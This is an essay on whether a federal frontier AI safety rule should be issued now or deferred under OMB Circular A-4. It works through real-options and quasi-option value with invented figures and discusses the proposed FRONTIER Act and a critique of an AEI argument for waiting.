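# Waiting for better information or acting now: the timing of a federal frontier AI rule under Circular A-4

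## What Circular A-4 says about delaying a rule

Circular A-4 is guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to federal agencies on analysing the benefits and costs of their rules. Most of it covers measurement, such as what to compare a rule with, how to assign a dollar value to a death averted, and how to discount future effects. A few paragraphs address whether an agency should issue a rule yet. OMB lets agencies treat delay as a separate alternative when more information could change the decision, but it also expects them to count the harm that the delay would allow.

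Those paragraphs matter a good deal for any federal rule on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The circular has a place for the arguments on both sides. Supporters of waiting point out that nobody can put a well-founded probability on an AI catastrophe and that a rule written for this year's models may not suit next year's, while supporters of acting now reply that nobody could undo a catastrophe that happened in the meantime.

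### Regulatory analysis and its review

Federal agencies write rules under authority that Congress gives them by statute. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires executive agencies to send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within OMB, before publishing them. For the biggest rules, the agency must also send a regulatory analysis, which sets out the need for the rule, the alternatives, and the benefits and costs of each. Circular A-4 is the manual for that analysis. John Graham, who ran OIRA when the circular took effect, wrote in a memorandum to senior officials that it applies to "economically significant" rules, which generally means those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more (Graham, 2004, *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*).

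A serious frontier AI rule would probably meet that threshold. The effect on the economy includes benefits as well as costs, and an agency that claimed to prevent catastrophes could hardly value the benefit at less than $100 million a year. Even a cheap rule would likely go to OIRA, because the order also covers rules that raise novel legal or policy issues, though that kind of rule needs a much less detailed analysis.

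OIRA, nicknamed the "regulatory czar" (Legal Planet, *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*, 2022), can send a rule back to the agency. The review generally lasts up to 90 days, but officials can shorten or extend it, according to Legal 500's *EPA Sends Revised TSCA Risk Evaluation Procedures Rule To OMB For Review* (2026). The process is internal to the executive branch. The order creates no right that an outsider can enforce in court, and a president who wanted to speed up or block a rule could change the procedure by signing a new order.

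Every regulatory analysis needs a baseline, which OMB normally takes to be "no action", the agency's best assessment of what the world would look like without the rule. This forecast has to account for changes in the market and the actions of other governments. For frontier AI, the baseline already includes developers' published safety policies and frontier-safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois. A federal agency could therefore count as benefits only the risk reduction that its rule would add to these safeguards. If the agency expected the state laws to work well, the federal rule would look less valuable and a delay less harmful.

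Agencies often cannot put a number on the main benefit at all. For those cases OMB recommends break-even analysis, which the circular also calls threshold analysis: the agency finds the value of the unknown quantity at which the rule's benefits just equal its costs, and then asks whether the true value is likely to lie above or below it. An invented example shows the method. Its figures serve only to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of anything. Suppose that a frontier AI rule would cost developers $5 billion to set up, money they could never recover, and $1 billion a year to run for five years. The total is $10 billion, or $2 billion a year. Suppose also that the catastrophe in question would cost $1 trillion. Leaving discounting aside, the rule breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of that catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500:

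$2 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 0.002 a year.

For a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the rule would have to lower the annual probability by two percentage points. An official can use this calculation to see what she would have to believe to issue the rule, though it does not provide the missing probability. The calculation compares issuing the rule now with never issuing one, and she may also be able to issue it later.

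### The passage on uncertainty

OMB discusses the choice between acting now and waiting for better information on pages 38 to 40 of the 2003 circular, at the start of its discussion of uncertainty. It first says that agencies should disclose what they do not know, how good their data are, and how their assumptions affect the result. If the science is too unsettled to assign probabilities, an agency may present several plausible scenarios, along with any evidence that helps readers judge which is most likely. An agency writing about AI catastrophe would probably use this approach for at least part of its analysis.

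When uncertainty has a significant effect on the conclusion about net benefits, OMB says the agency should consider doing more research before it starts a rulemaking. Every rule involves some uncertainty, and an agency that waited for all of it to clear would never regulate, so the uncertainty that matters is the kind that could reverse the conclusion. If a frontier AI rule would have positive net benefits under every plausible scenario, not knowing which scenario is true is no reason to delay it. In other cases, OMB's reason for pausing is that "the costs of being wrong may outweigh the benefits of a faster decision", especially when the rule involves irreversible or large upfront investments.

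If the uncertainty matters and comes from a lack of data, the agency may include deferral pending further study as an explicit regulatory alternative in its analysis. Deferral differs from the no-action baseline, which includes no plan to revisit the matter, because the agency intends to answer a question and expects to make a decision afterwards. The agency must compare deferral with the other alternatives on the same terms, counting its costs, including that of the study, rather than simply state that the time is not ripe.

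Circular A-4 applies the theory of real options to the timing of a rule. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a costly step later, and its value comes from that flexibility. OMB says an agency can assign a benefit to the option to delay when two conditions hold. Uncertainty must fall over time, either because information arrives by itself or because someone pays to gather it, and some of the costs of acting must be irreversible. The agency should then treat that benefit as a cost of acting immediately. This cost is the lost chance to decide with better information, and it does not appear in any company's accounts.

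The condition about learning matters because waiting a year can be worthwhile only if the agency might learn something that changes its decision. Suppose the invented rule would lower the annual chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.25 percentage points, a little above break-even. Over five years, it would prevent $12.5 billion of expected harm at a cost of $10 billion, for a net gain of $2.5 billion. If the agency started a year late, having learned nothing, four years of the rule would prevent $10 billion of expected harm at a cost of $9 billion, and the net gain would fall by $1.5 billion to $1 billion. Discounting would narrow the gap somewhat, since the setup cost would come a year later, but it would not close it at the rates of 3 and 7 percent that OMB prescribes.

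But right after the real-options point, OMB says the agency must also carefully analyse the burdens of delay, including any harm to public health, safety and the environment. In the example, the cost of delay is the $2.5 billion of expected harm that the rule would have prevented in the lost year. OMB does not discount harms that are hard to measure, and it does not exempt the agency from considering them when the science is immature, which is when deferral looks most attractive.

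An agency that decides to go ahead with a rule despite the uncertainty should also explain why the costs of developing more information, including the harm from delayed protection, exceed the value of that information. For frontier AI, the agency would have to name the question that more research might answer, say how long the answer would take and how likely it would be to change the rule, and compare this with the risk to the public in the meantime.

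This requires an agency that acts to explain its decision. OMB requires no equivalent explanation from an agency that does nothing, as much because of the procedure as because of the text. Agencies write a regulatory analysis to accompany a rule, so if officials never propose a rule, reviewers at OIRA receive no analysis of the burdens of delay. The circular treats acting and waiting symmetrically only once an agency has proposed a rule. An opponent of regulation who cites the circular as a reason to wait is relying on half of the passage, but the procedure enforces that half.

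To meet this burden, the agency has to show that learning more would cost more than it is worth, and it can count the harm from delay as part of that cost. It does not have to show that the uncertainty has gone or that catastrophe is likely, so the burden is not a presumption against acting. If the danger during the delay is large and the research is slow, the agency's explanation could be short.

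The wording also favors delay in a subtler way. The only irreversible things OMB mentions in this passage are investments, meaning money spent on compliance that can't be recovered. It lists harm to health and safety among the burdens of delay but doesn't say that such harm can also be irreversible. An analyst could take this as a reason to count irreversibility only against the rule. I see no logical reason to do so, since a loss that no later decision can repair also removes options, and OMB gives an example of such a loss elsewhere in the circular.

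Circular A-4 lists different compliance dates among the alternatives that agencies should consider. OMB says that delaying a rule's implementation may sacrifice a large part of its benefits, and gives the example of a fishery whose spawning stock collapses while the rule is pending. It also describes an industry that needs a year or more to plan its production runs and can comply far more cheaply with enough notice. An agency can therefore change when duties begin without delaying its decision on the rule. For frontier AI, that could mean publishing requirements now and applying them to models that developers start training next year. Developers would spend less on hurried changes, but the agency would have settled the rule's content early, and would benefit from anything it learned in the meantime only if it was willing to amend the rule.

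Legal Planet calls OMB's guidance since 2003 on uncertain catastrophic outcomes vague, and suggests that it may not have been state of the art even when OMB wrote it. The criticism is fair for the passage on delay, which contains no formula or worked example. Its central comparison requires an estimate of the expected harm from waiting, which an agency can't calculate without a probability. For rules with annual effects above $1 billion, OMB does ask for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty, and it allows structured expert judgement as an input. An agency could therefore survey specialists on AI risk and calculate a probability distribution from their answers, though a reader might reasonably doubt how much the specialists knew.

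### Revision in 2023, reinstatement in 2025

OMB issued a new version of Circular A-4 on 9 November 2023, and it began to apply on 1 March 2024 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, 2023). OMB announced in its official notice that the new version superseded and rescinded the 2003 text. On 12 February 2025, OMB put the 2003 text back in force with memorandum M-25-15, which is on the White House list of OMB memoranda.

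The reversal may have made a difference to the timing of rules. The draft of the 2023 revision suggested real options analysis for "some situations", with exhaustible resources and endangered species as the examples. *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (2023), a public comment from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, objected that the method deserved extensive use, and added that agencies rarely discuss irreversibility or the value of postponing action. The 2003 wording does not restrict the method to particular subjects, so an agency regulating AI can invoke it without first arguing that AI resembles an exhaustible resource or an endangered species. If the comment is right about practice, though, the agency will find few earlier analyses to follow.

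The White House list, which runs to 24 June 2026, shows no later memorandum on the circular. In October 2026 The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation*, a policy event announcement, still treated OIRA review and cost-benefit requirements as current. The reform it advertised would end them only for tax and transfer rules. The announcement does not mention Circular A-4 by name, so it is weak evidence about the circular. The 2003 text probably remained in force through late 2026, though there could have been a change that neither source would show.

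### The FRONTIER Act

No agency can yet apply the passage to a general frontier AI safety rule, because Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. The most developed candidate is the FRONTIER Act. It began as part of a 269-page discussion draft on AI policy generally, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. They then split the draft into separate bills, including one for the safety provisions (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the safety bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

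The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon or the model's escape from its developer's control. On the invented figures above, preventing one incident a year at the $1 billion minimum would not cover the rule's cost, so the case for the rule would rest on the deaths prevented and on less likely but far larger losses.

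Larger developers would have more duties. A large frontier developer, one with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years and revenue above $50 million, would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, called a frontier AI framework, and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses whether its safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Every assessment of a developer would therefore involve the same unknown probability that complicates the regulatory analysis.

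A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules through ordinary public notice and comment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this authority as narrow. It also describes the Secretary's power to issue emergency orders against a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and a ban on new state transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations for frontier AI. The ban is aimed at the state statutes that are part of the no-action baseline. If it took effect on enactment but the federal duties began later, there would be less protection in between than before the statute, and any delay in the rules would do more harm.

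The bill's prospects are uncertain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relayed a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly override only state laws less strict than the federal one, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The roundup mentions no change to the rulemaking deadlines. H.R. 9925 lapses when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, so the next Congress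 would need a new bill.

### Who decides to wait under a statutory deadline

Section 3 of the U.S. House of Representatives text provides that the Under Secretary "shall" issue three sets of regulations, each within 180 days of enactment. They cover the minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, the licensing and oversight of verification organisations, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to matter. If this provision became law, Congress would have already decided the timing, and the Under Secretary could not lawfully defer any of these rules for two years while the science improved, however valuable the new information might be.

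Setting a deadline in statute takes the timing decision out of the circular's reach, because Executive Order 12866 binds agencies, not Congress. No one has to give the House an analysis of the value of keeping the option to delay, or of the harm from waiting, before it votes on a 180-day deadline. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost the budget, which covers neither question. Legislators may still weigh both considerations, and Congress is entitled to decide that the country has waited long enough.

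The agency would still have to give OIRA an analysis of any economically significant rule. When a statute rules out the option the agency would otherwise prefer, OMB asks the agency to identify the constraint and estimate its cost, partly to inform Congress. So the Under Secretary could report that another year of study would have been worth, say, $1 billion, and still issue the rule.

OIRA normally reviews a significant rule twice, as a proposal and in final form. If it took its full 90 days each time, the reviews alone would take up the 180 days, leaving no time for drafting or public comment. Under the executive order, agencies facing a statutory deadline must schedule their work to leave OIRA time for review, as far as practicable. Missing a statutory deadline is unlawful, but agencies do miss them, and the usual recourse is a lawsuit asking a court to compel the overdue action.

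A late rule would affect some duties more than others. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks one year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying if that came later. Because the bill itself lists what a framework must cover, this duty would still take effect if the Under Secretary were late with the minimum requirements, though it would be less detailed. A delay would matter more for independent verification, because developers could not hire a licensed organisation until the licensing rules existed. Missing that deadline would in practice postpone verification.

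The Under Secretary would keep a fair amount of discretion over timing within the deadlines. She would have to issue minimum requirements by day 180, but she could make them modest at first and add to them as evidence came in. The bill directs her to review them at least yearly and update them as she finds necessary or appropriate. Rules on reporting formats and redactions are optional and have no deadline. The bill also sets no deadline for her to grant a first licence to a verification organisation.

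The bill also lets her raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine who falls under the rules, and requires her to consider every two years whether to do so. If experience showed that the statute covered too many developers, the agency could release some by regulation, after a lag of at least 180 days. She could not lower the thresholds, so if a dangerous model appeared below the computing threshold, the agency would have to go back to Congress.

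## The value of waiting when a decision cannot be undone

The theory behind Circular A-4's passage on delay comes partly from environmental economics and partly from finance. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher began the environmental part with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. In the standard problem, an official must decide whether to develop a tract of wild land. She can preserve it now and still develop it later, but she can't undo development. She doesn't know how much the land is worth in its natural state, though she may learn this from research before she has to choose again.

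An official who preserves the land for now can choose again when she knows more, and she will develop it then only if the research finds nothing of much value. A conventional analysis, which compares the expected benefits of developing and preserving and picks the larger, treats the choice as now or never and so undervalues preserving. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally involve some restriction of development.

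### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. It is the gain from being able to learn before deciding, given that the official has put off the irreversible step. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the difference between two ways of waiting:

Quasi-option value = (value of waiting, then choosing with new information) − (value of waiting, then choosing on today's information)

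If B stands for the benefits in the second period and θ for whatever the official doesn't yet know, this becomes:

E[max{B(preserve, θ), B(develop, θ)}] − max{E[B(preserve, θ)], E[B(develop, θ)]}

E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the official learns θ and then picks the better course. In the second, she picks the course that looks better on average and can't change it later. The first term can't be smaller than the second, because an official who learns something is free to ignore it. Quasi-option value is therefore never negative, and it is zero if nothing she could learn would change her choice. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, because an official who cared only about average results would still gain from learning.

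Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, also interpret quasi-option value as a subsidy. If the official ignored the prospect of learning, a government could lead her to the right choice by paying a preservation subsidy equal to the quasi-option value.

Quasi-option value can matter without being very large. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, worked through a partly hypothetical case about a wild relative of corn in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico. The plant is perennial, unlike ordinary corn, so breeders might use it to spare farmers the cost of replanting every year, but only if its habitat survives. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and about $0.8 billion from preserving it, and the quasi-option value was $328 million. A planner should therefore develop the land only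 if the first-period benefits of doing so exceeded those of preservation by at least $328 million. A planner who ignored the possibility of learning would leave out this requirement.

Quasi-option value resembles what decision theorists call the value of information, which is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. The value of information compares the result of her best first move when information is coming with the result of her best first move when it is not. Quasi-option value makes the same comparison but assumes that she waits in both cases. If developing at once is the best choice even when research is on the way, the value of information is zero, because she would never use the information, but the quasi-option value can still be positive. Fisher and Hanemann show that quasi-option value is always at least as large as the value of information.

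These results assume a choice between developing everything and developing nothing. *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some of them need modifying when the official can choose any amount of development in between. This matters for regulation because an agency can usually choose how strict to make a rule.

### Real option value

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck approached the same problem from finance in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They treated an investment opportunity like a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price later. A firm that can wait until next year to build a factory has a similar option, which it gives up if it builds today.

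*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates the value of waiting with a factory that costs $800, which the firm can't recover, and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now has a net present value of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the net present value is $386, or $86 more.

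The firm should wait in this example because the factory is expensive. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, since the revenue it would lose by waiting would outweigh the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. Pindyck also describes firms that can't wait long, for instance because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. The shorter the possible delay and the greater the loss from waiting, the less irreversibility should affect the decision.

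Traeger writes the Dixit-Pindyck option value as follows:

Dixit-Pindyck value = max{act now, wait and learn} − max{act now, never act}

The Dixit-Pindyck value measures how much better off a decision-maker is when she can wait and learn than when she must choose now or never. It is net of what she loses by waiting. If that loss is greater than the benefit of learning, she acts now and the value is zero. Quasi-option value does not subtract the loss. In the widget example, quasi-option value is about $114 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is $86. The difference is the year of revenue the firm gives up by waiting, minus what it saves by paying for the factory later.

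Economists have confused quasi-option value with the Dixit-Pindyck option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two were formally equivalent. Traeger reports that Mensink and Requate corrected Fisher in 2005, and Traeger's own paper works out the general relationship. Usage still varies. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* defines its subject as the increase in expected benefits from waiting rather than making the better of the two immediate commitments, which is close to the Dixit-Pindyck measure. When a regulatory analysis reports an "option value", readers should check whether the analyst has already subtracted the cost of waiting.

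### A frontier AI rule in numbers

The following example applies this reasoning to frontier AI, using invented figures that replace the earlier ones. Suppose that issuing a rule commits $6 billion that cannot be recovered. There is a 0.4 probability that the risk from frontier models is high, in which case the rule yields $20 billion in benefits from year two onward. Otherwise it yields nothing. If the agency waits two years, it will learn for certain whether the risk is high and can still issue the rule in time to collect the same benefits. The example leaves out discounting.

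Acting now is worth 0.4 × 20 − 6 = $2 billion, so the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the agency waits, it will spend the $6 billion only if the risk proves high, for a net gain of 20 − 6 = $14 billion. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 14 = $5.6 billion, or $3.6 billion more than acting now. The entire difference comes from avoiding a useless $6 billion expense when the risk proves low (0.6 × 6 = $3.6 billion).

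So far, the example has assumed no harm in the first two years, so waiting costs nothing. Now suppose that frontier models may do harm during the wait that the rule would have prevented. The cost of delay, D, is the expected amount of that harm, averaged to include the chance that none occurs. The value of waiting falls to $5.6 billion − D, while acting now is still worth $2 billion. The Dixit-Pindyck value becomes $3.6 billion − D, or zero if D is more than $3.6 billion.

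The quasi-option value stays at $3.6 billion regardless of the size of D, the harm during the wait. That harm occurs whether or not the agency learns anything, so D appears in both terms of the formula and cancels out.

| Expected harm during the wait (D) | Acting now | Waiting and learning | Quasi-option value | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.0bn | $5.6bn | $3.6bn | $3.6bn | Wait |
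| $1bn | $2.0bn | $4.6bn | $3.6bn | $2.6bn | Wait |
| $3.6bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | $3.6bn | $0 | Either |
| $5bn | $2.0bn | $0.6bn | $3.6bn | $0 | Act now |

An opponent of the rule could therefore correctly say that the quasi-option value of waiting was $3.6 billion, even when waiting would be a mistake. The figure measures only the value of learning to an agency that has already decided to wait.

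An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and favor acting now by overlooking that an agency that waits can still issue the rule later. Suppose D is $2 billion. Compared with never having a rule, acting now is worth $4 billion, made up of the original $2 billion and the $2 billion of harm it prevents in the first two years. That is more than the quasi-option value of $3.6 billion, but Traeger counts the opportunity to issue the rule later separately, as the "simple option value", which here is $2 billion even if the agency learns nothing. In Traeger's decision rule, acting now is best only if its net present value exceeds the sum of the two option values. That sum is $5.6 billion, so waiting is better by $1.6 billion.

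The distinction matters because OMB asks agencies to account separately for the option to delay and the burdens of delay. If an agency enters the quasi-option value as the value of the option and D as the burden, subtracting D gives the correct net gain from waiting. Subtracting D from the Dixit-Pindyck value would count the harm twice.

In this example, the value of information equals the Dixit-Pindyck value, but discounting would make them differ. At OMB's 3 percent rate, postponing the $6 billion by two years would save roughly $340 million in present value, even if the agency learned nothing. If no harm occurred during the wait, only the Dixit-Pindyck value would include this saving.

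### When the value disappears

The agency gains from waiting only if it is uncertain about something that affects its choice, acting now involves a cost that it can't recover, it will learn more before the later decision, and it will still be able to act then.

If the agency already knew that the risk was high, acting now would be worth $14 billion. Waiting would be worth the same minus any harm in the meantime, so the agency would have no reason to wait.

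The case for delay depends heavily on how much of a rule's cost could be recovered by repealing it. Suppose the agency could issue the rule today, repeal it in two years if the risk proved low, and recover the full $6 billion. Acting now would then be worth $5.6 billion, as much as waiting, and the public would have the rule's protection from the start. If repeal recovered half of the money, acting now would be worth 8 − 6 + (0.6 × 3) = $3.8 billion, and the gain from waiting would shrink from $3.6 billion to $1.8 billion before any deduction for harm.

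The example also assumes that two years of waiting would settle the question completely, which favors delay. If the agency learned nothing, waiting would be worth 2 − D and could not be the better choice. With imperfect information, the value would fall between these two cases. The models of Arrow and Fisher's successors also assume that what the official learns doesn't depend on what she does first. Fisher and Krutilla thought this plausible for wild species, since botanists learn about a plant by studying it rather than by clearing its habitat, but they acknowledged that the result depends on this assumption. If officials can learn only by acting, some action may be worthwhile for the information alone, even if they later regret committing the resources. An AI rule that required developers to report incidents could be worthwhile for this reason.

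Waiting is worth less if the agency might be unable to act later. A court might have narrowed its powers by then, or Congress might be deadlocked. Suppose D is zero, but the agency has only some probability of being able to issue the rule after learning that the risk is high. Waiting is then worth $5.6 billion multiplied by that probability. That is still better than acting now if the probability is 50 percent, but not if it is below about 36 percent.

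### Rinehart's case against passing AI bills

Rinehart's *The Value of Waiting* (2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, uses real options to argue against rushing AI legislation. Rinehart says governments that change the rules for every innovation risk getting them wrong, and that in new markets it is often better to wait and see where problems arise. He is responding to the "pacing problem", the common complaint that technology changes faster than law, which many people take as a reason to hurry.

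The theory supports his point that the speed of the technology is not in itself a reason to regulate. The choice in the example depends on the harm that occurs during the lag and what the agency learns from it, not on how far the law lags behind. But his claim that waiting is "often" best for AI is empirical, and he offers no cases to establish it.

His next premise is that the real choice is between regulating now and deciding later. He takes this from a passage by the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan on how firms adopt technology, and says the same applies to regulators. This is the strongest part of the argument. A now-or-never analysis leaves out the option to decide later, and that option is why waiting beats a rule with a positive net present value when D is small.

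Rinehart then says that regulators own a real option, because they can act now or hold their authority in reserve. But no federal agency can yet issue a general frontier AI safety rule, so the option to wait belongs to Congress, which may not be able to act when better information arrives. A statute that authorised an agency to regulate without requiring it to would give the agency the option Rinehart describes. His argument therefore counts against bills that impose duties immediately, but much less against bills that only grant powers.

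He also says that a new regulation's total value includes the value of preserving flexibility. Taken literally, this wrongly counts the option as a benefit of regulating. An agency that issues an irreversible rule gives up some of its flexibility, which is why Circular A-4 treats the lost option as a cost of acting.

Rinehart never argues in the post that AI regulation is hard to reverse, which the theory requires. If all the costs of regulating could be recovered, the agency could regulate now and correct the rule later. Rinehart says that poorly conceived state laws could leave people worse off than before, but if legislators could quickly repeal a bad law, that risk would be little reason to wait. He also assumes that waiting would show regulators what needs regulating. Both assumptions may be right, but they need evidence.

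Rinehart argues that existing law already covers much of the gap that delaying a rule would leave. He counts more than 500 AI-relevant federal regulations, standards and other governance documents. He also mentions algorithmic discrimination cases, an open Federal Trade Commission investigation, and the government's consumer protection and product recall powers. He says an explicit statute is just one means of governance and often the least efficient in a fast-changing industry.

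If existing law does prevent much of the harm, D is smaller and waiting is safer, but counting documents can't establish that it does. Most of the powers on his list deal with discrimination, deception or defective products, and someone would have to show that those powers could stop a developer from releasing a model capable of catastrophic harm. Since he wrote, states have passed frontier-safety statutes that may strengthen his claim, though he warned against state-level lawmaking.

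The same premise also reduces the benefit of a new rule. Suppose existing law would prevent half of the $20 billion in harm. The rule would then prevent the other $10 billion if the risk were high, and issuing it now would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 6 = −$2 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would be enough to reject issuing the rule today, without real options. The option to reconsider in two years would still be worth 0.4 × 4 = $1.6 billion. If Rinehart is right about existing law, his simplest argument is that the rule would add too little.

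Rinehart concedes that a regulator's option to wait creates uncertainty for the companies it may regulate. He thinks this helps to explain why Meta supports federal legislation on children's apps, because complying with one federal law is easier than dealing with many state laws and lawsuits. This fits Pindyck's argument that firms delay irreversible investments when they are unsure about future conditions, and that a government trying to encourage investment may do better with stability and credibility than with tax incentives. An agency that keeps its options open can therefore make companies postpone their own decisions, including investments in safety. Rinehart doesn't weigh this further cost of waiting against the benefit.

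Rinehart gives two more answers to critics who say the risks are too high to wait. The first is that speculative risks belong at the federal level and that rushed state laws handle them badly. Real options theory can't settle which level of government should act, and a reader could accept this point and still support a federal frontier AI rule now. The second is that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. The theory supports valuing detection, because the gain from waiting comes from learning. But a warning helps only if someone can still act on it. Detecting a catastrophe as it happened would save nothing in the example, and detecting a dangerous model early might require a rule that makes developers test for danger.

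Rinehart also treats the regulation as the irreversible act, while much of the literature treats the activity that might be regulated as irreversible. Livermore, in *Patience Is an Economic Virtue*, applies real options to offshore oil, where the irreversible step is drilling. He argues that the Department of the Interior, which leases the seabed, allows drilling too early because it frames its decisions as now or never and ignores the value of delay. Among the legal scholars he surveys, Jody Freeman and Adrian Vermeule used option value to explain why agencies sometimes hesitate to regulate, while Cass Sunstein used it to justify parts of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious risks before they have proof.

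Both kinds of irreversibility can occur in one decision. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy. Some people argue for waiting because the science is improving and money spent on controls can't be recovered, but warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible. The chapter suggests that the method can handle this if analysts include the extra damage in the decision, but it leaves open how well the method works when nobody knows the probabilities. For frontier AI, the corresponding step would be to estimate D, which Rinehart does not do. He therefore gives good reasons to think that the quasi-option value of waiting is positive, but not that waiting is better than acting.

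### Real options in the 2023 draft

OMB considered how widely agencies should use this kind of reasoning when it revised Circular A-4. It released the draft, *Circular A-4* (2023), for public comment and peer review on 6 April 2023. The draft included a paragraph on real options, which the Center for Growth and Opportunity reproduced in its comment. The paragraph suggested using the method where irreversibility is material, for example with exhaustible resources or endangered species, and where the timing of economic developments is central to a rule's benefits and costs.

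Unlike the 2003 passage, the draft also addressed irreversible harm. It said that postponing a regulation's effects could cost more "when regulating to protect against irreversible harms", and that preserving a natural resource today could keep future uses open. It also suggested that agencies short of data might collect it as part of the regulatory action, learning while they regulated. An agency that wanted to act early on frontier AI would have found more support in this paragraph than in the 2003 passage now in force.

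In its comment, the Center for Growth and Opportunity argued for using quasi-option value more widely on the grounds that regulation is generally irreversible, since governments seldom withdraw rules. It said agencies should therefore ask of any rule how easily they could revoke it, how uncertain its effects are, and what they would gain by postponing it. The Center acknowledged that a positive quasi-option value doesn't mean an agency must always wait, because the rule's expected value may be higher still.

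The criticism is partly fair. The draft said only that the method "may be useful", and a hurried official could easily have read its two examples, exhaustible resources and endangered species, as the whole list. But the comment's summary shortened the draft's sentence, which made it seem to cover only those two. The full sentence would have covered any rule for which irreversibility or economic timing mattered, and a frontier AI rule could qualify on both grounds.

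The comment also cited an argument that can favor early regulation. Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, a legal scholar who advocates real options analysis, argued that when two reversible policies have similar expected net benefits, a government should prefer the more uncertain one, because it can keep the policy if it turns out well and repeal it if it doesn't. For the same reason, it might even be right to choose a policy with a lower expected value. On this view, uncertainty about an AI rule is a reason to try it, provided that repeal is realistic and would recover most of the cost.

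There is little evidence on how much wider use of the method would change agencies' decisions. The OECD chapter found few estimates of quasi-option value in environmental policy. One, a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. If frontier AI is similar, an agency would improve its analysis more by estimating the harm a rule would prevent than by refining its estimate of the option value of delay.

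## How hard a federal AI rule is to undo

In the invented example, the advantage of waiting fell by half when repealing the rule could recover half of its $6 billion cost. The Center for Growth and Opportunity doubts that governments can recover much of a rule's cost, and calls irreversibility "a structural feature of the regulatory process itself".

That claim conflates several obstacles. Companies can't recover some of what they spend on compliance, and the legal procedure for repeal takes time. People who gain from a rule may defend it, and some innovations may never happen because of it. An obstacle is irreversible in the theory's sense only if a later decision can't reverse the loss, or can do so only at great expense.

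### What repeal can recover

Compliance spending fits the theory best. A developer that has paid to test a model it has since retired can't recover the money, just as Pindyck's firm can't recover the price of its factory. But repeal ends some costs, such as audit fees and compliance salaries, and other spending stays useful without the rule, such as security that makes models harder to steal. An agency that treats all compliance costs as irreversible will therefore overstate the value of waiting.

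The repeal procedure delays repeal but does not prevent it, and companies keep paying during the delay. Suppose the $6 billion in the example consists of $2 billion at the start and $1 billion a year for four years. The agency issues the rule now and learns after two years whether the risk is high. By then companies have spent $4 billion, which no repeal can recover. If the risk proves low, an immediate repeal would save the last $2 billion, and acting now would be worth 2 + (0.6 × 2) = $3.2 billion. If repeal took a year, acting now would be worth $2.6 billion. If it took two years, repeal would save nothing, and acting now would be worth the original $2 billion.

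Political support affects whether officials would repeal the rule. Developers that have already paid to comply may want to keep a rule that newer competitors must also pay for. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verification organisations would earn revenue from the rule. Support may also mean that the rule works. A determined majority can overrule the rule's supporters, so their support doesn't make it irreversible. But an analyst should multiply the savings from repeal by the probability that it would happen. If a one-year repeal had only an even chance of going ahead, acting now would be worth $2.3 billion instead of $2.6 billion.

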